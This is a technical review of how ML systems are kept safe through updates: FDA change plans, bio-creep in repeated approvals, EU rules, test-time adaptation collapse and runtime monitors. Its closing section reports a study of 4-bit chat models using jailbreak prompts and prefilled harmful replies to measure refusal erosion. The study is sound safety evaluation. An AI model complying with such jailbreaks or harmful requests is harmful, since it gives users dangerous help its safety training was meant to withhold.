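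Most of the tests in these examples measure average performance on a sample of patients, so a change can pass even if it invalidates a local robustness certificate for one image. A manufacturer could add a formal property to the acceptance criteria and run a verifier on each new version, at least for networks small enough to verify.

### How many devices have a plan

Plans are still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examines 168 devices authorised in 2024 and finds plans for 28 of them (16.7%), including 15 in radiology. The 168 may not be all the devices authorised that year, since *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* counts 977 authorisations between January 2023 and June 2026, an average of 279 a year.

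That second study counts 1,614 authorisations since 1995. Most of them date from before the FDA finished its guidance in December 2024, so the great majority of devices in use probably have no plan. Without one, a manufacturer must submit a new application for any significant change.

### Fibresolve's first update

Fibresolve, made by the Californian company Imvaria, analyses chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. According to FDA records, Imvaria applied for clearance of a version with a change plan on 30 June 2025 and received it on 7 November, 130 days later.

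The clearance summary from the FDA (2025) lists three permitted changes: a new network architecture, new training data, and extra inputs besides the scan. Imvaria must show that each new version is equivalent to the previous one by the same statistical standards as in the original authorisation. The categories are broad, and "model architecture modification" could cover almost any redesign of the network. The tests therefore have to provide most of the protection, unless the full plan sets narrower limits than the public summary.

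Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), who include Imvaria's chief executive, describe the first update in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*. They say the plan was part of the device's original authorisation, but according to the FDA's summary, it was added later.

Version 2 combines the old network with a second one, which also takes the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath). If any of these is missing, the system uses version 1 alone. This happened for 29 of the 300 patients in the test.

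The team ran both versions on the same patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease that a test catches, and specificity is the share of patients without it that the test correctly clears.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Change, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% (34 of 83) | 44.6% (37 of 83) | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% (188 of 217) | 88.0% (191 of 217) | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

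The improvement is small enough to be chance, but version 2 only had to pass a non-inferiority test, which meant showing that it was not worse than the old version by more than a chosen margin. The plan set the margin at ten points. Both intervals lie well above −10, so version 2 passed.

Ten points is a lot for a test that catches only 41% of cases. A second rule is stricter. Each version must also meet the original targets of more than 30% sensitivity and more than 80% specificity. To show that its sensitivity is above 30% in a one-sided test at the 5% level, a version must detect at least 33 of the 83 ill patients. Version 1 detected 34, so a new version could miss only one more on this test set and still meet the sensitivity target.

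The choice of patients is a bigger weakness. Imvaria tested version 2 on the same 300 patients it used to get version 1 authorised, and their scans date from 2005 to 2018. The FDA had already noted in its *De Novo Summary (DEN220040)* that the original results may not generalise to more modern equipment. The test shows that version 2 is no worse than version 1 on old images, but it doesn't show how well either version works with today's scanners. The 2024 guidance recommends that manufacturers explain how they will supplement or replace old data so that the results reflect current patients.

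Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a new external validation, but argue that comparing two versions on a fixed set of known cases is far more efficient than running a clinical study for every revision. Their argument is reasonable for a change this small, where the two versions agreed on 290 of the 300 patients. It becomes less convincing as the network differs more from version 1 and the scans get older.

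### Decline through repeated approvals

For Fibresolve's first update, version 1 was both the original and the last approved version. From version 3 on, the two are different networks, and it matters which one the manufacturer compares the new version with. If each update may be one point worse than the version before it, ten updates can lose ten points in total, even though each passed its test.

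Statisticians call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials in which each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the one before. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, argue that the risk is greater for software because updates are quick and easy to release. They simulated several approval policies for a diagnostic classifier. A new version was acceptable if its sensitivity or specificity was higher than the reference's and neither was more than five points lower.

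In one simulation, each proposed version lowered either sensitivity or specificity by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25 points, alternating between the two. Every version was acceptable compared with the previous one, but after two updates both measures had fallen. When the policy compared each version only with the last approved one, it approved about nine updates on average. Sensitivity fell from 78.8% to 71.5% and specificity from 78.7% to 71.9%. A manufacturer could cause such a decline unintentionally, for example by simplifying its product or reducing the number of inputs.

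In a second simulation, the proposals improved for fifteen steps and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. In a third, every proposal was a large improvement on the approved version. The table gives the sensitivity under four of the policies.

| New version must be acceptable compared with | Gradual decline: final sensitivity | Ups and downs: final sensitivity | Large improvements: average sensitivity |
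|---|---|---|---|
| (no updates allowed) | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| Original version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| Every approved version, with a limit on errors | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |

Comparing each new version with the original prevents most of the gradual decline, because the total loss can't exceed one margin except by chance. But it works badly when the original was weak. In the second simulation, the first model had a sensitivity of about 70%, so a version that had lost most of the later improvements could still pass. This policy approved more than 40 versions and ended five points below the policy that used the last version as its reference.

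Requiring each new version to be acceptable compared with every earlier approved version avoids both problems. Feng and colleagues combined this rule with a limit on the number of mistaken approvals. A test at the 5% level can pass an unacceptable version by chance up to 5% of the time. If a manufacturer submits twenty unacceptable versions and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes can reach 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

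Their policy therefore gives the manufacturer an error budget of at most 0.2 expected bad approvals over any window of fifteen steps. Each proposal uses up part of the budget, and the manufacturer gets that part back when the proposal drops out of the window. If fifteen proposals share the budget equally, each test uses a significance level of about 1.3% instead of 5%.

Stricter tests also delay good updates. In the third simulation, the average sensitivity over the whole period was 75.3% under this policy, compared with 77.1% when each new version had to match only the last one and 79.0% when every update went through. A variant that gives the manufacturer more budget after each proven improvement reached 75.7%. The loss in sensitivity is fairly small, although a longer window or a smaller budget would increase it.

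The FDA's recommendation to compare each version with both the original and the last one falls between these policies. Suppose a plan allows a loss of one point from the last version and three from the original. Sampling error aside, the device can't end up more than three points below the original, however many updates follow. But it could improve by eight points and then lose them one at a time over the next eight updates. The FDA also leaves the margins and error rates to each manufacturer's plan, so the strength of the protection varies between devices.

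The fixed reference can also change. Manufacturers bring most AI devices to the US market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an earlier device. If the earlier device has a plan, they must compare the new device with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. But once the FDA clears an updated version in a later application, that version can serve as the reference for new devices. Devices could then drift over a series of clearances, as they can over a series of updates, although FDA staff would review each clearance.

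### What the controls cost in test data

A small margin is expensive to prove. Suppose the old and new versions are equally good but disagree on 5% of ill patients. For a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of passing, the number of ill patients needed is about

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² · 0.05 / δ²

where δ is the margin. A margin of ten points needs only about 31 ill patients, while a margin of one point needs about 3,100. In a group with the same proportion of ill patients as Fibresolve's test set, that means more than 11,000 people. So a manufacturer with 300 patients has little choice but to accept a wide margin, which is also the condition under which repeated approvals can do the most damage.

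Lowering the significance level of each test from 5% to 1.3%, as in the error budget, increases the number of patients needed by about half. In their simulations, Feng and colleagues supplied new labelled patients at every step, 200 in the second simulation and 650 in the third. Fibresolve's 300 patients took thirteen years to collect, and surgical tissue supported the diagnosis for 95% of them. Few manufacturers could collect another set like that for every update.

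A developer can avoid collecting new test data for each modification by reusing the same test set, but may then learn from each result and gradually fit the model to those particular patients. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022), by Feng, Pennello and colleagues, several of whom work at the FDA, describes an existing remedy. The developer sees only coarse results, and the test is strict enough to allow for every modification the developer might have proposed in response to them.

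If the developer learns only whether each version passed, there is one possible first proposal, at most two second proposals, four third proposals and so on. Ten rounds therefore give at most 1,023 possible modifications. Dividing a total error of 5% among them leaves about 0.005% for each test. By the formula above, the test set must then be about 3.6 times as large as for a single test. Ten separate test sets, with the same 5% divided among them, would need to be about 19 times as large in total, so reusing one test set requires much less data even with this strict correction.

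The correction is stricter than necessary, because successive versions of a model usually make similar predictions. The 2022 study accounts for that correlation. In its experiments, the new procedures controlled the rate of bad approvals and approved substantially more good modifications than the earlier methods.

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that the earlier controls on bio-creep work only if all the data come from one unchanging distribution, so they can't be relied on if the patients change. It studies approval policies for shifting data. Feng and colleagues had already seen the problem in a simulation where the proposed versions were worse on average but looked better at certain times. Their error-controlled policy approved some of these versions, and its average sensitivity was 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for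 leaving the original model alone.

This is a serious limitation, because drift is one of the main reasons to retrain a network. An old test set can't reveal the drift, and new data from a short period may favour a version that does badly in the next period. Feng and colleagues suggest a compromise in which human experts do a full analysis every couple of years and the automatic policy handles the updates in between.

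### The European Union's substantial modification

The European Union's AI Act has a similar arrangement, but it defines the changes that need a new assessment instead of those that don't. Providers of high-risk AI systems must carry out a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before putting a system on the market. Under Article 43(4), they must repeat it after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements. A change to the intended purpose for which the system was assessed also counts.

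For systems that keep learning in use, Article 43(4) says that changes to the system and its performance are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. This is close to the FDA's plan, except that the FDA always reviews the plan itself. Under the Act, providers of many high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, assess their own compliance, so no outside body has to approve the list of permitted changes. Medical devices that already need an independent assessment get an outside review.

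The definition depends more on a change's effect than on its type. If a provider quantises a network without having planned to, the change is substantial if accuracy or robustness falls below what the Act requires, but not if the network still complies. The provider therefore has to test the changed network to find out whether it needs a new assessment. Under Article 25, a hospital or other user that makes a substantial modification takes on the provider's duties.

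Under the Act as passed in 2024, the rules for most high-risk uses were to start applying in August 2026, and the rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices in August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

### General-purpose models

Developers of large language models have no equivalent list of approved changes. Instead, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way of complying with the Act, sets conditions that trigger a reassessment. Its safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, applies to models that pose systemic risks. Signatories must reassess a model when they have reason to think that their earlier case for its safety no longer holds, for example because further training, access to new tools or more computation per answer has materially changed its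 capabilities. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the assessment before releasing the changed model. Rounding a model to fewer bits would require a reassessment only if the developer had reason to think it weakened the earlier case.

A trigger applied to each change separately can miss a gradual decline, as can a comparison with only the last version. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company has since revised, counted changes together instead. It called for a new comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements.

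### Vehicles and aircraft

Car makers can send new software to vehicles that are already on the road. UN Regulation No. 156, which governs such updates in the countries that apply it, requires the manufacturer to determine whether an update affects any system covered by the vehicle's type approval. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the approval authority. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI safety in road vehicles, includes a chapter on safety measures during operation.

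Aviation is stricter about learning in service. The second issue of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper on machine learning, published in 2024, covers networks that developers train beforehand and freeze at approval, and excludes networks that continue to learn in flight. An airline supplier can still retrain a network on the ground, but the new version needs approval as a design change.

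## Letting the model adapt in use, with a check on each update

Freezing a network in service, as EASA's concept paper requires for aircraft, keeps the running network identical to the approved one. Its inputs can still change, however, so a frozen network can become unsafe. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of photographs with added noise, blur, simulated bad weather and similar damage. At the most severe level, an unadapted classifier labelled only 18.0% of the images correctly. An operator could collect labels and retrain the network, but it would keep making decisions in the meantime.

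Zhou and Levine (2021), in *Training on Test Data with Bayesian Adaptation for Covariate Shift*, argue that developers can't foresee every shift, and that it is hard to train one network to withstand them all. They prefer to let the network specialise in the shift it encounters. But they note that in the standard statistical model of classification, unlabelled inputs carry no information about how to classify them. Adaptation must therefore also assume that most of the new inputs have one clear label, even if nobody has recorded it. If so, a classifier that is uncertain about many of them is probably wrong about some, and making it more confident may help. This assumption is more reasonable for photographs of cars and bicycles than for borderline tumours.

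### One update, step by step

Most later methods build on Tent, which Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, designed for networks with batch normalisation. This type of layer rescales the values inside the network so that they have a standard mean and spread. Tent handles each batch of inputs as follows:

1. In each normalisation layer, it computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the new batch and replaces each value x by (x − μ)/σ. An ordinary network would use the mean and deviation from training.
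2. The layer multiplies the result by a scale γ and adds a shift β. The network then produces its predictions, which the system uses.
3. Tent computes the entropy of each prediction, H = −Σ p_c·log p_c, where p_c is the probability the network gives to class c. With two classes, H is 0.69 for a 50–50 prediction, 0.33 for 90–10 and 0.06 for 99–1.
4. It moves every γ and β one small step in the direction that lowers the average entropy. The new values take effect from the next batch.

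Tent changes only the scales and shifts, which make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. On small photographs with the most severe damage, it cut the error rate from 40.8% to 14.3%. Most of that gain came from the first step, renormalising, which alone cut the error to 17.3%. In one hard case, where Wang and colleagues moved a classifier from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

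### How errors reinforce themselves

With two classes, the margin m determines the probability of the first class, p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). Differentiating the entropy gives

dH/dm = −m·p·(1 − p)

A step that lowers the entropy therefore moves the margin further from zero, whatever its sign. The formula doesn't include the true label, so the step reinforces a wrong answer as much as a right one.

Errors can also spread to other inputs, because all inputs share the same scales and shifts. Suppose a batch contains three inputs with margins 1, 1 and −1. The network puts the first two in class A, wrongly in the case of the second, and the third in class B. Let the update change only a shift b that the network adds to all three margins. The first two inputs each pull b upwards by 0.197 and the third pulls it down by 0.197, so b rises. If later batches look the same, b keeps rising, and once it passes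 1 the third input also lands in class A. Two of the three labels are now wrong, yet the total entropy has fallen from 1.75 to 1.42 and will go on falling towards zero. (Tent can also change the scale, which in this example would keep the third input in class B, but the error on the second would still become more confident.)

This process ends in *model collapse*, where the network gives nearly every input the same few labels, or just one. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023) traced such failures to the absence of three conditions that earlier tests had assumed: all inputs share one type of shift, they arrive in batches, and every class is equally common. In medical screening, the classes are far from equally common. If a hundred healthy images arrive for each diseased one, the healthy images almost entirely determine the shared shift, and the network could drift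 towards calling everyone healthy.

A collapsed network is also unlikely to recover by itself. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) describes gradients that grow sharply as collapse begins and then drop almost to zero. The formula above explains the drop, because at a margin of 10 the pull is only 0.0005.

*Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early remedy called EATA. It skips inputs for which the network's predictions have high entropy, because their gradients are unreliable, and inputs that resemble those it has already used. It also penalises changes to the weights that matter most for the original task, because the team had found that adapted networks got worse on undamaged images.

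### Gains and failures over long runs

Many methods try to stabilise adaptation with a second copy of the network, called the teacher. The first copy, the student, trains to match the teacher's outputs. After each update, the teacher's weights are reset to a mix of 99.9% their old values and 0.1% the student's, which smooths out sudden errors. But after n updates the original weights' share in the teacher has shrunk to 0.999^n, which is 37% after 1,000 updates and below 1% after 5,000. By then the teacher is almost entirely an average of past versions of the student, including their mistakes.

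Sójka and colleagues tested this with the training objective of CoTTA, the method that introduced teachers to test-time adaptation. Accuracy was 27.3% on one pass through ImageNet-C, compared with 18.0% without adaptation, but averaged only 7.9% over twenty passes. With a fixed teacher, accuracy was 28.8% on one pass and 31.3% over twenty. Updating the teacher more slowly only postponed the problem, so a short test can favour a method that later fails. When the teacher kept 99.99% of its old weights at each update instead of 99.9%, the full CoTTA method beat the fixed teacher over twenty passes but fell far below it over a hundred.

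In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) compared many methods on a long stream of images in which one type of damage gradually changes into another. The table shows the percentage accuracy of some of these methods at three levels of difficulty.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 |
| CoTTA | 17.5 | 9.8 | 1.5 |
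| EATA | 49.5 | 39.2 | 0.8 |
| ROID | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 |
| ROID, full resets at fixed intervals | 49.7 | 40.1 | 15.4 |
| ROID, selective resets | 51.4 | 42.8 | 22.2 |

ROID continually blends some of the original weights back into the adapted network. A full reset restores all of them, which removes the accumulated errors but also everything useful the network learned while adapting, so accuracy drops after each reset. Lim and colleagues' method resets only when it detects signs of collapse. It averages the network's outputs over a batch and measures how concentrated they are on a few classes. If the concentration exceeds its running average, the method restores the layers nearest the output, and it restores more layers when the excess is larger.

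The gains are large on the easy and medium streams. On the hard stream, even the best method is wrong almost four times in five, so for safety it is more useful to ask whether the system should be running there at all.

A better frozen network can provide some of the accuracy that adaptation would otherwise add. With a vision transformer instead of the older network in the table, accuracy on the easy stream was 54.9% without adaptation, and ROID with selective resets added 6.6 points instead of 17.5. Khazem and Mohamed Serouis (2026), in *Adapting Without Gradients*, note that the standard versions of Tent and EATA do nothing on many newer networks, because those networks have no batch normalisation to adjust. On damaged small photographs, four such networks averaged 86.7% accuracy without adaptation. Two older networks averaged 72.0% without adaptation and 85.7% with Tent.

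### Verifying while the system runs

Each adaptation step produces new weights, so a certificate for the original network stops applying to the running one after the first batch. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (Wei and Liu, 2021) proposes that the system prove the property for the current network and input region at every time step, before it uses the output. If the property fails, the system stops and engineers repair the network. The proof can be narrower than one made before deployment because it only has to cover inputs near the current one.

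To keep up, the verifier reuses its earlier splits, much as IVAN does, and prepares for changes in advance. In the paper's small example, the input lies between −5 and 3 and the output must stay between −2 and 12. The verifier has split the inputs at −1 and shown that the left half gives outputs from 2 to 10 and the right half from 0 to 5. The lower end of the input range then moves to −6. The right half hasn't changed, so its result stands, and the verifier has two ways to avoid recomputing the left half:

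- It may already have checked a wider range, from −6 to 0, whose outputs lie between 0 and 12.
- If the output can change at most twice as fast as the input, a move of 1 shifts the outputs by at most 2, so they still lie between 0 and 12.

For weight updates, the verifier uses weight ranges like those from continual learning, and computes new ones when an update leaves them.

Wei and Liu tried this on a four-layer network that predicts a person's movements for a robot. A fresh check took 11.6 seconds on average. Reusing the splits cut this to 3.9 seconds, and adding weight ranges cut it to 0.43 seconds. When only the last layer changed, the fastest combination took 0.12 seconds. These proofs covered about 93% of the input region, so under the paper's rule the rest would have needed more work before the robot could rely on the output. The speed-up shrinks when inputs or weights change faster,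 so the check is slowest during abrupt shifts, when the operator needs it most.

This network had an advantage over Tent because it learned from the difference between its predictions and the movements that followed. Without such feedback, a formal check can miss collapse, the main failure of test-time adaptation. A fully collapsed network gives every input the same label. No small change to an image can alter that label, so the network passes every local robustness check. The operator therefore also needs to know how often the labels are wrong.

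### Reshaping the old test set

Cheng and colleagues estimate this from the developers' existing labelled test set. While the system runs, a monitor counts how often the values of selected neurons fall into each of several bins. It stores only these counts, not the images. An optimiser then removes as few images as possible from the test set to bring each bin's share of the images that are left within ε of its share in operation. The developers measure safety performance again on the remaining images.

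Suppose one neuron has low values for daytime images and high values for night images. The test set has 800 daytime images and 200 night images. The network gets 95% of the daytime images and 80% of the night images right, for an overall accuracy of 92%. In operation, the two kinds are equally common. Removing 600 daytime images from the test set gives it the same mix, and accuracy on the remaining 400 images is 87.5%. If the test set's shares may differ from those in operation by five percentage points, removing 556 daytime images is enough, and the estimated accuracy is 88.2%.

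Choosing which images to remove is harder with several neurons, because removing an image to correct one neuron's counts may spoil another's. Cheng and colleagues therefore write the problem as a mixed-integer program with one yes-or-no variable per removable image. They tested it only in a feasibility study, on 20 neurons near the output of a digit classifier.

The method can change the proportions of the old images but can't add new kinds. If the test set contains no images of snow, removing images won't show how the network performs in snow. The method also assumes covariate shift, meaning that the old labels are still right, and that the chosen neurons reflect the relevant differences between inputs. Cheng and colleagues designed it for a network that stays fixed, because they consider retraining safety-related components problematic. In an adapting network, the same neuron value may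 mean something different after an update, and the monitor would be adding up counts from many versions of the network.

### An alarm that needs no new labels

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for a network that keeps changing. The monitor tracks the average error rate of all the versions used so far, each on the inputs it handled. It raises an alarm when a lower bound on that average exceeds an upper bound on the original network's error rate on the original kind of data by more than a set tolerance, such as five percentage points.

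As there are no labels, the monitor uses the network's uncertainty, meaning 1 minus the probability of its top class. It flags every prediction whose uncertainty is above a threshold. Some flagged predictions are nevertheless correct, and some errors escape the flag, so

error rate = flagged − flagged but correct + missed errors

In operation, the monitor can measure only the first of these three shares. It measured the second before deployment, on labelled data. Schirmer and colleagues assume that the second share in operation is no higher than this earlier value plus the share of missed errors. The error rate is then at least the flagged share minus the earlier value. For example, if the earlier value was 6% and the monitor now flags 30% of predictions, at least 24% of all predictions are wrong.

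The guarantee limits false alarms. If the average error rate never exceeds the limit, the probability that the alarm ever sounds is at most a chosen level (20% in the experiments), however long the system runs. This holds for any adaptation method and any pattern of shift, provided that the inputs are independent and the assumption about flagged predictions is true. Checking that assumption in operation would require labels. The team had labels in the experiments, and there the assumption held almost everywhere for adapted networks, with slight violations at the start.

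There is no matching guarantee that the alarm will detect a failing network. If the network makes wrong predictions with high confidence, the monitor flags fewer of them, the lower bound falls, and the alarm may not go off. Tent makes this more likely because it is designed to lower uncertainty. Schirmer and colleagues therefore reset the uncertainty threshold after each update by running the new version on 1,000 labelled images from the original source. With this reset, the alarm went off within 25 steps under severe image noise for every adaptation method they tried, and did not go off when the error rate remained acceptable. It also detected a network they had deliberately made collapse by using a very high learning rate. Uncertainty worked badly as a signal for methods that adapt only the last layer, so they had to use a different one.

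Using a running average causes another delay. Suppose the network's error rate is 15% for 1,000 batches and then suddenly rises to 60%. With a limit of 20%, even the true average doesn't cross the limit until 125 batches later. The collapse in the experiment happened within a few steps of the start, before the network had a long record of low error to dilute it. An operator could restart the average at regular intervals, but would then have to divide the permitted false-alarm probability among the restarts.

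### Deciding whether to accept an update

*Certifying Whether to Adapt* (Ariq, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for deciding whether to install an update before it is used, whereas a monitor reacts only after a bad version has been in use. The rule computes an upper bound on the update's error rate on the new data minus that of a fixed baseline, such as the original network. The bound is the sum of three parts: the difference on old labelled data, an allowance for the change in the inputs, and an allowance for any change in how labels depend on inputs. The operator installs the update only if the total is below zero by a chosen amount, and otherwise keeps the baseline.

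Unlabelled inputs can't provide the third part. The proof compares two situations with exactly the same inputs, where every correct label is 0 in one and 1 in the other. No procedure that uses only inputs can distinguish them, although a classifier that is perfect in the first is always wrong in the second. The operator has to assume a limit on how much the correct labels for the same inputs can change, or obtain some labels.

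For the second part, the decision can depend on whether the rule uses only how far the inputs have moved or also the direction. In one artificial test, an update raised the error on old data by 57.6 points and lowered it on new data by the same amount. In all 1,000 repetitions, a bound based on distance alone rejected the update, and a bound that used the direction accepted it. A simple comparison on the old test set would also have rejected the update.

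The rule was much more conservative on real data. Ariq and colleagues applied it to Covertype, a dataset for predicting the type of forest on a plot of land, and simulated moving the classifier to other areas. The rule rejected every update. Installing the updates would have raised the error rate by up to 2.75 points on average in the main experiments, so rejecting them helped, but never adapting the classifier would have worked equally well. A direct test using 10,000 labels from the new area found some rejected updates that lowered the error rate, though by less than a point.

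The rule is not yet useful for image classifiers. It requires describing the inputs with a small number of states, but a deep network's behaviour varies within each state. On two benchmarks of damaged images, the allowance for this variation alone averaged 45.9 points, which would outweigh almost any improvement. The team presents these results as a diagnostic and does not claim that they certify a network.

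Khazem and Mohamed Serouis use an empirical check instead of a proved bound. Their method, CASTER, does not change the network's weights. It stores the typical position of each class among the network's internal features, estimates from each new batch how the features have moved, and shifts the stored positions to match. To check the shift, CASTER reverses it on the images it has classified confidently and measures how far each class then lies from its original position. The score is the largest of these distances divided by the smallest distance between the original positions of any two classes. If the score is above 0.8, or the batch contains too few confident images or classes, CASTER discards the adjustment and uses the frozen network's answers.

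Across 307 test cases, the score was above 3.9 whenever the adjustment lowered accuracy by more than 10 points, so the check would have stopped all of those adjustments. Adjusting every time lowered accuracy by 3.35 points on average, while adjusting only when the check allowed it raised accuracy by 1.69 points. The adjustment failed most clearly on ImageNet-C, where a batch of 64 images has to represent 1,000 classes. It lowered accuracy by 21.2 points there, and the check rejected every batch.

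The score can't rank the updates that remain. Higher scores among them tended to go with larger gains, because a big shift raises the score and also leaves more accuracy to recover. Some harmless cases scored as high as 8.9. The check also doesn't work for other methods. When placed in front of Tent, it accepted 4.3% of updates and kept 0.6% of the available improvement. The score describes the features before the update, and Tent changes those features. An operator who switches to a different adaptation method has to validate a new check.

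### Falling back to a checked version

If an update is rejected or an alarm goes off, the operator needs another version to run. The obvious choice is the last one that passed a full check, which the operator has to store complete and unchanged, including the normalisation statistics from training, because Tent discards them. The stored copy is also the right reference for measuring harm. Khazem and Mohamed Serouis warn that comparing each version with its immediate predecessor makes harmful updates look benign. Medical software can decline through a series of approvals for the same reason.

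Restoring all the original weights returns the system to a network with known test results and valid certificates. The selective resets of Lim and colleagues keep more accuracy, but they produce an untested combination of original and adapted layers.

Even a complete, well-tested fallback may be unfit for the new inputs. The operator turned on adaptation because they expected the old network to fail on these inputs, and on the hardest stream in the comparison above, that network was right 1.3% of the time. The rule by Ariq and colleagues guarantees only that the chosen version is no worse than the baseline, so if the baseline is dangerous, the chosen version may be too. A limit on the error rate, like the one Schirmer and colleagues use, addresses this better. However, their assumption failed throughout for the unadapted network under severe noise, so the false-alarm guarantee doesn't cover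 the fallback in that case.

When neither version is acceptable, the operator has to stop using the network. A breast-screening service can return to human readers, though this takes more work. A moving vehicle can't just switch off its perception, so its engineers need a simpler system that can stop the vehicle, and they have to check that system under the new conditions too.

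## Does quantisation leave a language model's safety behaviour intact?

An operator who quantises a language model changes it once, before release, and so has time to check it. No verifier can handle a chat model, so the check has to be a test rather than a proof. The operator can test quality, by checking whether the compressed model still writes accurate and fluent text, or test safety directly, by sending harmful requests to the exact build that users will get. (A build is one runnable version of a model, with its weights, number format and software.) The safety test is worth running only if a build can keep its quality and still behave less safely than the original.

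A 4-bit copy of a model uses about a quarter of the memory of the 16-bit original and is nearly as capable. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) points out that third parties often make these copies with a single command, and that people usually check only capability.

### Two shifts in opposite directions

Kaya gave the same prompts to three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters and to their 4-bit copies. A larger language model then labelled each reply by whether it did what the prompt asked.

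In one setting, Kaya gave the models 562 harmful requests and filled in the first eight tokens (words or pieces of words) of a compliant reply. A copy of each model with its refusal removed generated these openings. Refusal is weakest once a reply has started to comply, so any erosion should be easiest to detect in this setting. In the other setting, the models received 400 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a request to get past a model's safety training, and began the reply themselves. The table shows how many percentage points the 4-bit copies gained or lost.

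| Model | Harmful replies, first words supplied | Compliance with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +6.2 (18.0% to 24.2%) | −2.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 | −10.3 (45.0% to 34.8%) |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.6 | +3.8 |

Only the two changes with percentages beside them are statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

The 4-bit copy of Llama also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, 15.2% compared with 9.5% before quantisation. It refused plain harmless requests about as often as before. Llama's apparent improvement therefore seems to come from refusing jailbreak-style requests more often, rather than from recognising harm better.

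Kaya had first looked for effects on 200 other jailbreak prompts. Qwen3-4B's compliance rose by 10.0 points on those prompts but by only 3.8 points on the 400 new ones, where the rise was no longer significant. Llama's drop shrank from 14.5 points to 10.3. An audit that reports an effect only on the prompts used to find it will tend to exaggerate the effect.

### Why a changed answer proves little

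A chat model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Where two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny change in the weights can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply then differs. Kaya found that the 8-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B reproduced only 8% of the original's replies token for token, even though the 8-bit copies tested assign almost exactly the same probabilities to a reference text as the originals.

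The judge's label changed for 54 of the 562 prompts. Of those replies, 29 became harmful and 25 stopped being harmful, so the overall rate of harmful replies rose by only 0.7 percentage points. A list of just the 29 prompts that the original refused and the compressed copy answered would be accurate, but it would be almost no evidence about the copy's safety because it would omit the 25 changes in the other direction.

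At 4 bits, the label changed for 101 prompts, of which 68 became harmful and 33 stopped being harmful. The share labelled harmful therefore rose by (68 − 33)/562, or 6.2 percentage points. Kaya used McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts whose label changed and checks whether changes in either direction were equally likely. If they were, a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand times.

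Random sampling, which most deployed chat models use, changes about as many answers as quantisation does. Two sampled runs of the unquantised Llama-3.2-3B disagreed on 18.9% of prompts, and a run of the unquantised model and a run of its 4-bit copy disagreed on 19.4%.

The size of Qwen2.5-3B's shift is less certain than its direction. Kaya also labelled 400 pairs of replies by hand, without knowing which build had produced which reply, and the shift measured from these labels was 19.4 points (interval 6.0 to 33.4). Most replies reached the 128-token limit, and the judge tended to count a reply as harmful only if the harmful content had already appeared, while Kaya counted replies that had clearly begun to deliver it. Kaya was the only human annotator, so nobody has checked these labels independently.

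### Fake rounding errors

Rounding adds an error E to the weights W, so the 4-bit copy has weights W + E. If any disturbance of that size changed refusal in the same way, the change would be a property of the model, and every 4-bit format would probably produce it. Kaya tested this on copies with fake rounding errors. Some had the real errors shuffled among neighbouring weights, and some had random noise of the same overall size. Another copy, W − E, had the sign of every error reversed.

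For a small change, the shift in a model's compliance rate is roughly

shift ≈ g · E = Σ g_i·E_i

where g_i is the sensitivity of the rate to weight i. Reversing every error reverses the sign of this sum, and halving every error halves it. Shuffling keeps the errors the same size but breaks their connection with the sensitivities, so the sum is about as likely to be positive as negative. If size were all that mattered, the shuffled and mirrored copies would shift in the same direction as the real one.

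| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, harmful replies | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit error | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Mirror image | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled (three copies) | −1.8 to +2.7 | −7.3 to −1.0 |
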